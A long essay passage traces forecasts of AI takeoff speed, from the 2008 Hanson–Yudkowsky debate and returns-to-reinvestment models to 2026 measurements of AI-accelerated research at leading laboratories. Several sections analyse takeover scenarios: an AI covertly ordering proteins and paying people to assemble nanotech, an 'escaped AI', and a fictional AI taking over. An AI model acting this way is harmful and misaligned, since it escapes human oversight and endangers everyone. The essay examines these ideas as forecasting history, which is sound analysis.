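Hanson preferred to start from the whole economic record, which he divided into three modes of roughly steady growth. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters. Farming economies doubled about every 900 years, and industrial ones double about every 15. Growth therefore became nearly 280 times faster with the change to farming, then 60 times faster again with the change to industry. If machine intelligence brings a fourth mode and a jump of similar size, the doubling time falls to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own published ranges varied around this, with a week to a month in his 2008 article and a month to a year in a 1998 paper that Yudkowsky cites.

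Hanson also expected growth to accelerate. An economy that doubles every month becomes about four thousand times larger in a year. But he expected the growth rate to jump once and then hold steady, as it did after the earlier transitions, whereas Yudkowsky expected each gain to raise the rate again.

Yudkowsky objected to the categories, writing that to use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI "is very nearly to finish your ...". The complaint is fair, especially as two earlier jumps are very little to extrapolate from. He also thought that world output was the wrong thing to watch. In a much later exchange, he said he mainly expected growth to stay at 5 per cent a year and then everybody to fall over dead in three seconds. He saw no reason for a stage at which the economy grows by 3,000 per cent a year. Economic figures could not refute such a forecast, or confirm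 it in time to be useful.

Hanson replied that everybody has to neglect some details, and the question is which ones. A hammer resembles a mask if you want to hang something on the wall, and other heavy objects if you have to carry it. Economists had tried out their ideas about innovation on many known cases, while Yudkowsky's ideas about optimisation and recursion were mostly new. Hanson wanted to see them work on familiar cases before he trusted them on an unfamiliar one. Yudkowsky never really met this demand. His best defence was that a new combination of well-understood parts can behave like nothing before it, and a person who understood atoms could in principle have foreseen life.

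On 12 November 2008 Hanson had opened the debate with a thought experiment about UberTool, an imaginary company seeking money from a venture capitalist. UberTool has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it will improve them repeatedly in private until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson granted that tools do improve one another in cycles. But he said these "storms" usually die down soon, and no more than three in all of history had permanently changed the world's growth rate. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool's would be another.

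The next day Hanson named Douglas Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people use computers to build better tools for building better tools, and he then led a team that did so. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and e-mail. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that a good tool needs a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights", which usually build up in a large community of makers and users.

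Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart "flabbergasting". Engelbart's tools helped with typing, drawing and finding documents, but people still did the thinking with the same brains. If a tool speeds up a tenth of a team's work, even an infinitely fast version raises the team's output by only a ninth. The loop of self-improvement runs down because the other nine tenths of the work takes as long as before. Yudkowsky said Engelbart lacked "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its own structure.

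That answers the example better than it answers Hanson's explanation for it. A program that can rewrite the part of itself that thinks may still need thousands of small insights to do it well. It would have to find them itself, and whether it could keep speeding up depends on how quickly they become harder to find.

### An equation for the disagreement

The 2013 report gave this question a name, returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can put its ability into getting more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. Yudkowsky sketched three cases:

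- **Fizzle.** Returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort, because the easy discoveries run out and the remaining possibilities are too many to search. If 1,000 units of effort bring a gain of 6.91, then putting that gain back in raises it to about 6.915, and further rounds add next to nothing.
- **Combustion.** Reinvestment a little more than pays for itself, as in the world economy. No single AI matters much beside billions of people, and growth speeds up gradually as machines do more of the work.
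- **Explosion.** An AI improves itself through software, or by buying or stealing computer time, so it does not have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory. Like the immediate neutrons in the pile, these gains come back at once.

For the last case he appealed to evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. So, he argued, large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially growing effort, even for a process as slow as natural selection. In a footnote he called this "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison is still evidence against the idea that minds were already meeting sharply diminishing returns at our level. But evolution adapted these brains to life in small groups, and the difficulty of producing better hunters may be a poor guide to the difficulty of producing better AI researchers.

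He asked each side to write down its curve of returns, so that people could test it against history, and he presented the task as an open problem. A very simple curve already clears up a good deal:

dI/dt = cI^k

Here I is the system's ability and the left-hand side is how fast it rises. The number k expresses how strongly present ability feeds back into improvement. (It is a different number from the pile's multiplication factor, for which Yudkowsky also used the letter k.) The constant c sets the pace. If ability starts at 1 and c is 1 per year, the equation gives these times:

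| k | First doubling | Doubling from 500 to 1,000 | Whole thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 18.5 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 hours | just under 1 year |

The three systems are hard to tell apart at the start. When k is below 1, each doubling of ability takes longer than the last, although ability never stops rising. When k is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date, so some physical limit must intervene before then.

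The 1996 sum is the case k = 2 with c at a quarter per year, and the equation likewise reaches infinity after four years. Hanson's history is roughly the case k = 1, with c jumping upwards at each change of mode. So the two men disagreed chiefly about k. But k determines only whether growth explodes, and c sets the time scale, so an argument that returns are high doesn't show that growth would take days or hours. With k at 2 and c at one hundredth per year, the thousandfold gain takes a century. With k at 0.5 and c at 100, it takes seven months, even though that growth never explodes.

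The equation also casts doubt on the keyhole. The thousandfold gain takes about ten years at k = 0.9 and about five at k = 1.1, so growth neither fizzles nor finishes within a week in either case. The sharp divide at k = 1 concerns the very long run. Over the range that matters to people, a broad band of k values gives a rise that an observer would call soft, as long as c is moderate. A real system's k would also change over time, with a burst after each big insight and a lull when the easy gains were gone.

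### Chess ratings and the returns to research

To measure k, researchers need a scale for ability, and their choice of scale can determine the answer. Chess has a good one, the Elo rating, in which a player 100 points ahead should win about 64 per cent of the time. A post by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, compares the ratings of chess programs with Good's claim about ultraintelligent machines. Over more than thirty years, the ratings rose in nearly a straight line, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially. *The Curve of Capability*, a LessWrong essay, describes the same pattern as a rule that each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of points.

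This looks like strongly diminishing returns, but every 100 points also multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8. A straight line in ratings is therefore an exponential curve in odds, and the record fits either interpretation. Progress in Go did not follow a smooth curve. In the 1990s, extra computing power did nothing for some of the best Go programs, which relied on knowledge that people had written in by hand. Programmers then found a new way of searching that let programs use the extra power. Neither chess nor Go programs do research on chess or Go programs, so at most they are evidence of how hard it is to make progress.

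A better measure compares software progress with the research that produced it. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency of their software lets twice as many of them run. If r is above 1, each doubling of total effort more than doubles the number of AIs, so the next doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

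Economists usually write the speed of progress as proportional to R^λ × S^(1−β), where R is research effort and S is the level of the software. The parameter λ accounts for researchers getting in one another's way, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Then r is λ/β. If the number of AI researchers is proportional to S, the exponent k in the equation above becomes 1 + λ − β, which is greater than 1 exactly when r is greater than 1.

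Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated r for several kinds of software in 2024. Their estimate was a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought gave a central estimate of about 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. These figures make an explosion a real possibility but don't establish that one would happen. The computing power available for experiments also grew along with the staff in the years they cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the computers. Even if r is slightly above 1, k would also be only slightly above 1, and the thousandfold climb would be only moderately faster than under exponential growth.

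### The laboratories in 2026

In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam set out a sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Less than six weeks later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a measurement relevant to the debate, having spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic interviewing staff and studying internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look anyone outside a leading laboratory has published at whether AI is speeding up AI research.

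METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, where scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

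The AI Futures Project's forecasters used this to estimate AI's own contribution, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts at 1.7 times the historical pace. That is roughly 1.9 with a fifth of the increase removed. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. One of their simpler methods assumes no further acceleration and still predicts such an AI by the end of that year. It could therefore come soon whether or not k is above 1.

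Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained that doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the work. Part of every model's improvement comes from using more computing power to train it, so for overall progress to have doubled, the part that comes from better methods must have sped up two or three times. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If that matters as much as their labour, she reasoned, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the figure by now should be around ten. Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve. Cotra compared this to giving each researcher ten days of work for every calendar day, which is worth more than ten ordinary colleagues. The same difference between faster researchers and more researchers had confused the exchange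 of 1998.

Self-reports of this kind should be read with caution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Thomas Kwa of METR considered the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If an engineer used to spend half the day on that other work, faster coding can at most double their output. Engelbart's difficulty was the same, but with a tenth instead of a half.

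Experiments may be such a bottleneck too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If labour becomes ten times as productive and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up only about 3.5 times. A laboratory with faster researchers has good reason to buy them more computers, and Tadepalli calculates that, allowing for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that growth in *training* compute did not explain the speed-up, but computers for experiments are separate. They matter for the loop because somebody has to build and pay for them, and a program can't produce them by editing its own code.

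Google DeepMind also credits the loop. It released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between 13 October and 18 November 2026. On 29 November its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of these models and how quickly they appeared. Here the term means that AI systems help researchers to design, tune and debug the next models and to generate training data for them. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop ran on its own.

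Kavukcuoglu was describing where the improvements come from, and the number of releases doesn't measure how fast the models get better. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI may be doing a growing share of the work while only just maintaining the old pace. This matches the case in the 1996 calculation where each doubling needs twice as much thinking as the last.

Acceleration can also have causes other than feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted straight lines and steeper curves to four measures of progress and tested which best predicted held-back data. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause seems to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and which came from a human insight, in Yudkowsky's sense of the word.

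To show that k is above 1, researchers would have to see AI keep raising the rate, after allowing for new staff, new computers and lucky ideas. One year at double speed is too short to show this, since a single jump in c would look the same. But METR also saw no strong diminishing returns so far, as Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Hanson said in 2008 that loops of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. The AI research loop in at least one large laboratory has not, although it depends on thousands of people and their computers and each cycle takes months.

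### Returns in the awakening plots

None of the stories about machines that wake up contains this argument, although some contain its conclusion. Vinge's 1992 prologue has the shrinking doubling times of the 1996 calculation, but his new mind is recovering an old design, so it doesn't have to ask whether the next improvement will be harder than the last. Campbell's F-2 builds a better machine because the story calls for one. In the *Terminator* films, Skynet learns at a "geometric" rate, which corresponds to k = 1 and is not an explosion. Ryan came closest to the sceptics' side, since P-1 has to wait while a company develops a new kind of memory, but he used the delay for his plot and drew no general lesson from it. Readers could get the picture of a mind that grows faster and faster from fiction, but the question of how much effort each gain takes came from economists and programmers.

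## Why the change was expected to take days or hours

A process can speed up at every step and still last a century, because the strength of the feedback doesn't determine how long each step takes. Anyone who expected a machine to go from human level to superintelligence within a week therefore needed a reason to think the steps would be short. Between 1993 and 2008, the writers in this circle gave several reasons, of very uneven quality, and also some figures that they didn't justify.

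### From "a day or two" to 75.8 hours

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge wrote that the runaway would probably be faster than any technical revolution so far, and that the event that triggered it might surprise even the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been changing some parameters. If computer networks were widespread enough, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". He then asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that", and said he had only analogies to offer.

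Vinge's main analogy came from evolution. Natural selection tests a change on real animals, but people can imagine the result first, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations much faster than we do might bring a similar jump. This is a fair reason to expect an acceleration, but it doesn't show whether the change would take years or days. Vinge cited Greg Bear's fiction for a period as short as hours. He left that sentence out of *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly revised version of the essay, but kept the mention of a day or two.

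By the 1998 discussion Vinge sounded surer. Replying to the commentators, he wrote that he expected a "superfast" transition, though he hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer". In September he ranked the possibilities as if he had to bet on them, which he called "really foolish". He put "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first, apparently meaning that superhuman intelligence would emerge quickly from many small processes working together. Second was no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage very complex software. Hanson, who had hoped to examine the argument for speed, gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle", complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about the timing but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them".

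Yudkowsky's estimates from the same year varied widely. In his comment for the discussion that Hanson organised, he wrote that the last stage could take "a fraction of a second", while his estimate on the mailing list was an hour to a year. He admitted that he had only an amateur's grasp of the "fast infrastructures" on which this depended. He relied on Eric Drexler, the engineer who had developed and popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, for the claim that they were possible. He added that he could reassure Drexler in turn if Drexler worried about whether anyone could program such fast computers. Each expert was confident about his own part, but Yudkowsky knew of nobody who understood all the parts well enough to predict the whole curve.

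The idea reached academic philosophy a few years later. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that the emergence of superintelligence "may be sudden", and that the step from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence "with revolutionary applications" might take "a matter of days rather than years". He reasoned that getting from the machines of the time to human level looks much harder than getting from there to superintelligence.

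That reason alone doesn't explain a change within days. Suppose it takes sixty years of research to reach human level, and the rest is ten times easier. At the same pace, the rest takes six years. To finish in three days, it would have to be about 7,300 times easier, or the researchers would have to become much faster, which needs a separate argument. To support the claim of sudden emergence, Bostrom referred readers to Vinge's essay and the 1998 discussion, which contained Vinge's analogies and objections from several people who doubted the conclusion.

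The most exact figure comes from a comment on *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), a blog post by Brad Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext form. Templeton complained that the word "singularity" was misleading because nobody would be able to point to the second when it happened. Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute replied that after a hard takeoff people might well look back on "the period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". He meant the number as an illustration, and presumably added the decimal for effect, but it shows how fast a change the institute's founders had in mind.

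When Vinge set his limit of 100 hours for a hard takeoff in 2005, he also listed works for each kind of takeoff. He named two books of forecasting, by Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, and a novel for a soft takeoff, but only a work of fiction, Bear's "Blood Music", for a hard one.

Other writers were vaguer about the speed. Vinge wrote of a change "perhaps in the blink of an eye". In *Excerpts from The Spike*, from his book on the Singularity, the Australian writer Damien Broderick describes a human-level machine that takes charge of its own development. Its speed doubles every eighteen months "or much faster", and it becomes superhuman in "(historically speaking) the blink of an eye", which could mean a decade.

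### What warning there would be

Vinge compared the onset of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, but he also listed symptoms to watch for. In 1993 he expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work as the Singularity approached. In 1998 he added that if engineers gave up predictable, step-by-step programming for methods more like biology, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might "best be described in animal (or at least biological) terms". Neural networks began to dominate AI research in about 2012, fourteen years later.

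This was a good prediction, but it fits badly with a takeoff that has no precursors. The two can be reconciled if the symptoms show that a takeoff is possible but not when it will happen. Even then, symptoms that appeared years ahead would give rivals and governments time to prepare.

The programmer Tim Tyler thought there would be no sudden onset. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, he quoted Bostrom's passage and objected to the idea of a machine of "roughly human-level" ability. He argued that machines have been overtaking people in one field at a time for decades, so a machine that equals us in some fields will be far ahead in others and far behind in the rest. He also doubted that progress would leap when the last slow human dropped out of the work, because machines would already be writing most of the code by then, and people would continue to review it, though less often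 as they gained confidence.

AI companies have followed much of this course. Programs wrote a growing share of the companies' code for years before anyone could say that they had replaced the programmers, and outsiders like METR could measure the effect as it happened. This makes a takeoff without any precursors very unlikely now. The final stage could still be fast, because human reviewers may be the last thing slowing the machines down, and a company under pressure could remove all of them within hours.

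### A million times faster

The simplest argument for such a fast change compares the speeds of chips and neurons. Yudkowsky (2006) gives the fullest version in a chapter drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Neurons typically fire no more than a few hundred times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Transistors switch billions of times a second. Yudkowsky concluded that physics would allow a brain a million times as fast as ours, which would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds.

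In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI used a more cautious sum. If a chip needs a thousand operations to do the work of one nerve impulse, it still comes out ten thousand times faster. What a machine could do in a day depends heavily on which number is right:

| Speed compared with a person | Thinking done in one day | Thinking done in one week |
|---|---|---|
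| 40 times | 40 days | 9 months |
| 10,000 times | 27 years | 190 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 2,700 years | 19,000 years |

The calculation compares one transistor with one neuron, but a brain has about 86 billion neurons working at once. On a low estimate, they handle about a hundred trillion signals a second. A single processor doing two billion operations a second, one per signal, would need about fourteen hours to imitate one second of brain activity. It would be 50,000 times slower than the brain, although its parts are ten million times faster than neurons. To make up the difference, engineers have to run enormous numbers of processors in parallel, and the overall speed then depends on how many they can afford and how quickly the processors can exchange data.

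One commenter under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* thought that manufacturers could build hardware to run AI a million times faster even with the chip-making methods of 2024, but that it would need special chips and be expensive. This makes Yudkowsky's million-fold speedup a limit that somebody might reach with a great deal of money and effort, and a poor guide to the speed of the first working machine.

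It is more useful to compare what people and machines produce. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts human behaviour at about 10 bits of information a second, using the game of Twenty Questions as an illustration. Twenty yes-or-no answers, or 20 bits, can pick out one thing among about a million, and a player thinks of that thing in a few seconds. Ordinary speech, at 150 words a minute and roughly five bits a word, comes to about the same rate. A language model that writes a hundred words a second is about forty times as fast as a speaker. That is a large advantage, but it means the model does little more than a month of human thinking in a day.

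A mind can also become faster without thinking better. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that ran faster. He expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years for a mind running a million times faster than ours. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would "add up to any human insight". Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, wrote that if we can model an insect now and have a million times the computing power in forty years, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects".

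Hanson argued against any simple link between speed and progress. Progress had become much faster over the last hundred thousand years although brains ran at the same speed, and its rate had hardly changed over the last century although computers had become much faster. The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers still contributed too little of the world's total thinking to make a difference. Hanson granted that this might be right. But he said that if total computing power kept growing at the same rate, the world might double its thinking every two years, and he wasn't sure that this was as fast as Vinge meant.

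### Computers that stand waiting

A new program might also advance suddenly because computers far more powerful than it needs already exist. Vinge expected the software to be the harder part, with "lots of false starts", so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. If the program arrives ten years after computers become powerful enough to run it, and their power doubles every eighteen months, they will be about a hundred times more powerful than it needs. Its owners could then run it a hundred times faster, or run a hundred copies. Bostrom pointed out that once the first artificial mind exists, another one costs almost nothing apart from the hardware.

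Predicting whether enough hardware would already exist required an estimate of the brain's computing power, and Vinge reported wide disagreement about it. At a 1992 workshop, a few participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than people assume, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion, ten million times the smallest estimate.

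In 1998 Yudkowsky thought he could build a superhuman AI within about ten years, given a substantial part of that year's Internet and an effort like the Manhattan Project. "We passed the point of no return in 1996," he wrote. He was more careful in his later chapter, where he imagined investors so impressed by an AI prototype that they pay for a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would make the AI anything like a thousand times as intelligent. But he noted that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', so a modest increase in hardware can sometimes support a great improvement in ability.

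Today's companies train their best models on the largest clusters they can build, so the first human-level program would have no much larger, unused computer to move to. But training a model takes far more computing than running a copy of it, so a company that spends three months training a model can use the same cluster the next day to run very many copies. This greatly increases the amount of work the company can do with the model, though each copy is no more intelligent than the first.

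The commenter who thought a millionfold speed-up possible added that an escaped AI would not have the special chips this required, and would be so slow as to be "effectively dead".

### From the village idiot to Einstein

In his chapter, Yudkowsky argued that people usually judge intelligence on a parochial scale, as something that Einstein had and a village idiot lacks. On a range from amoeba to human, he wrote, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into "a small dot". A program might therefore improve gradually past mice and chimpanzees, looking stupid to everybody, and then cross the whole human range within about a month. He didn't think this exact course plausible, mainly because he expected self-improvement to happen in jumps.

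If AI improves at a steady rate, the time it takes to cross the human range of intelligence depends on how wide that range is. Suppose researchers take sixty years to get from the bottom of the scale to the human range. If the range is one per cent as long as the distance already covered, they cross it in about seven months. If it is a tenth of one per cent as long, they cross it in about three weeks. Nobody has measured the width of the range, and distance on a scale of animal intelligence may have little to do with the effort that engineers need.

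Board games suggest that the range of human ability is wide, because programs took decades to cross it. In 1967 the chess program Mac Hack entered tournaments against people and played like a weak club member. A program called Belle reached master standard in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Mac Hack's first tournaments. In Go, a program could beat complete beginners by the end of the 1960s, but none beat one of the world's best players in a match until DeepMind's AlphaGo did in 2016.

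But in 2017 DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, starting from random moves and using no human games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had won the match the year before. A related program, AlphaZero, learned chess from the rules alone and overtook the leading chess program after four hours. Both programs crossed the whole human range within Vinge's 100 hours.

Researchers needed decades to find a method that works, but a program using that method needed only hours to learn. Games also suit this kind of learning unusually well. The rules are complete, so a program can play itself millions of times without waiting for anything outside the computer, and the winner is clear as soon as a game ends. Programming and mathematics are partly like this, since a computer can run code or check a proof. Language models have improved quickly in both fields. In 2020 OpenAI's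 GPT-3 usually got the product of two two-digit numbers wrong, and five years later models from two companies reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That progress took a sixth as long as progress in chess did, but still far longer than a month.

### Thinking time and acting time

A fast mind can't do much until something in the physical world responds to it. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford raised this point in 1998, writing that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". A resistive term is the part of an equation that stands for friction, such as the air resistance that grows with a falling stone's speed until the stone stops accelerating. Benford had in mind failures of power and support, and he thought anyone who passed through the Singularity would still depend on the rest of us for physical power. Vinge disagreed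 only with this last point. He found it plausible that the new minds would soon have their own infrastructure.

Max More, who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", made the objection more concrete. He argued that a superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of companies, officials and other people, who move slowly. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before the gains showed up in their productivity.

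Yudkowsky expected the change to take days or hours because of nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a molecular-scale machine that builds a copy of itself in a thousand seconds, so that the number of machines doubles about every seventeen minutes. After ten hours there would be over 68 billion. They would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, though Drexler added that they would run out of chemicals long before that. His calculation is the best nonfiction source for the idea that a technology could transform the world in days. It doesn't require superintelligence, except perhaps to design the first machine.

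In his chapter, Yudkowsky described how an AI with no equipment of its own might get such technology. It learns enough about how proteins fold to design some for a particular job, orders them by e-mail from commercial laboratories, and persuades or pays somebody to mix them. This produces a crude molecular factory, which builds a better one, and so on. He guessed that the process would take about a week, "imaginably", but he called the scenario "strictly something I am thinking of" and suggested that a mind with 19,500 years of thinking time in that week would find a quicker way. Laboratory work and delivery take up much of the week. Once the AI has its rapid infrastructure, though, further events happen at its own speed.

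Hanson had already criticised the nanotechnology part in 1999, in an essay that he reprinted during the 2008 debate. In his book with Yudkowsky, he argues that futurists imagine systems far more self-sufficient than any real ones. Besides controlling atoms, a single device that makes anything would have to do its own quality control, deal with its waste and recover from its errors, work that thousands of specialised firms now share. Hanson concluded that this would take much better artificial intelligence than anyone had. This is a strong objection to the idea that people might soon invent such nanotechnology, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's scenario, which begins with artificial intelligence of that kind.

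The remaining question is whether such a mind could get the design right without a long series of experiments. Suppose that human scientists would need ten years, or nearly 88,000 hours, to develop the technology. For a machine to do it in 100 hours, all the waiting for reactions, deliveries and test results would have to fit into those 100 hours, even if its thinking took no time at all. That is about a nine-hundredth of the time the scientists would need.

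A clever enough machine could run many experiments at once and skip those with predictable results. Yudkowsky thought it would need surprisingly few experiments. In a story on Overcoming Bias in May 2008, he suggested that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have Einstein's theory of gravity among its hypotheses by the third frame. Even if it did, Newton's theory would fit those three frames just as well. Physicists preferred Einstein's only after they had looked at the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight.

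Calculation can replace some experiments, but the computing time can grow quickly. In a common method for calculating how molecules behave, it grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system ten times as large takes a thousand times as long. The method also uses approximations that somebody has to check against real measurements.

Part of the scenario was tested in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Yudkowsky's AI would also have to invent new proteins that work together. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over some fifty years. A later machine can use those measurements without repeating them, which supports Yudkowsky's case. But it would have to make any missing measurements itself, including nearly all of those needed for molecular factories.

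An AI may also have to wait while it improves itself. A seed AI that edits its own code could install a new version in seconds. A neural network usually has to train its successor, which takes weeks or months for the largest models, and developing a new generation of chips takes longer. Yudkowsky's timescale of hours was more plausible for the self-editing AI he expected than for the neural networks that were later built.

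### How the estimates moved

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replaced his earlier single sentence about difficulty with a formula in which the speed of the takeoff equals the effort put into improving the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Effort jumps once the machine does most of the work on itself, so the takeoff speeds up unless resistance rises at least as much. He thought a takeoff lasting decades was improbable but left shorter timescales open.

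The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth to measure the speed of a takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He called a takeoff slow if the world's output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even his slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one, because somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first, and that version will already have changed the world.

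In 2023, Tom Davidson of the foundation Open Philanthropy used a quantitative model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of all mental work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. His middle estimate was about three years, with superintelligence probably less than a year after that. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI program is better at programming than the best humans in March 2027, and superintelligence arrives by about the end of the year.

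In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares treated the speed of the change as hard to predict and the outcome as easy to predict. In their illustrative story, an AI called Sable does its decisive thinking in one night on a huge cluster of chips. It needs far longer to take over because it depends for a time on people and their factories.

| Forecast | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | A sudden awakening | The "Post-Human era" | A month or two, or a day or two |
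| Yudkowsky, 1998 | AI with superhuman scientific ability | The Singularity | An hour to a year |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Roughly human-level AI | Superintelligence with revolutionary applications | Perhaps days |
| Yudkowsky, 2006 | Mastery of protein folding | Molecular nanotechnology | About a week |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do a fifth of mental work | AI that can do all of it | About three years |
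| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A superhuman programmer | Superintelligence | About nine months |

The forecasts have different start and end points, so they aren't directly comparable. Davidson's three years begin well before any machine is as capable as a person, and if Vinge had counted from there, his day or two might also have been years. But even for the final stage, the later forecasts no longer predict hours. The later writers also specify the work that has to be done in the time they allow, and much of it is training and experiments.

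The early texts give separate reasons for expecting the change to take hours, but none combines them into a calculation of that figure. Chips switch far faster than neurons, programs have mastered games in an afternoon, and Drexler's replicators would multiply in hours if anybody could build one. The most detailed estimate is Yudkowsky's week, which is longer because he had to allow for laboratories and couriers. For the shorter times, Vinge twice cited a story, and they also match the timescales of fiction. Campbell's machines save the Earth in a few days, and the mind in Vinge's own novel grows up in days and then in seconds, so the people who saw the beginning are still there at the end. A forecaster who started from the time needed for experiments, factories and training runs would have been unlikely to arrive at 75.8 hours. Still, the resemblance to fiction doesn't prove that anyone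 took the number from it, since thinking speed alone could have suggested something similar.

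## Why one system was expected to pull ahead of all others

Even if a takeoff lasted only a week, a thousand machines might go through it together. Hanson expected machine intelligence to make the world economy double every month or so, but he doubted that any one project would own the result. He rejected locality, the claim that the gains stay inside the project that makes them, and on 18 November 2008 he called locality his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky. He saw a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 per cent.

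How far a head start puts the leader ahead depends on both speed and locality. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate, but one started three months later. The table shows how much more capable the leader is in two cases, one where the projects share nothing and one where the follower can copy each gain after two weeks.

| Time for ability to double | Leader's advantage, nothing shared | Leader's advantage, gains copied after two weeks |
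|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 1 year | 19 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 1 month | 8 times as able | 38 per cent |
| 1 week | 8,000 times as able | 4 times as able |

With one doubling an hour, a one-day lead amounts to a factor of 17 million. In one of the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson also used the example of an hourly doubling and called such rapid growth the hardest part to believe. A doubling would take far less time than one team's usual lead over another, and less time than anyone would need to react. Anyone who accepts a takeoff of hours has therefore accepted most of the case for a single winner, while anyone who expects it to take years needs a separate reason to think that rivals could not copy the leader.

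### Big wins or small insights

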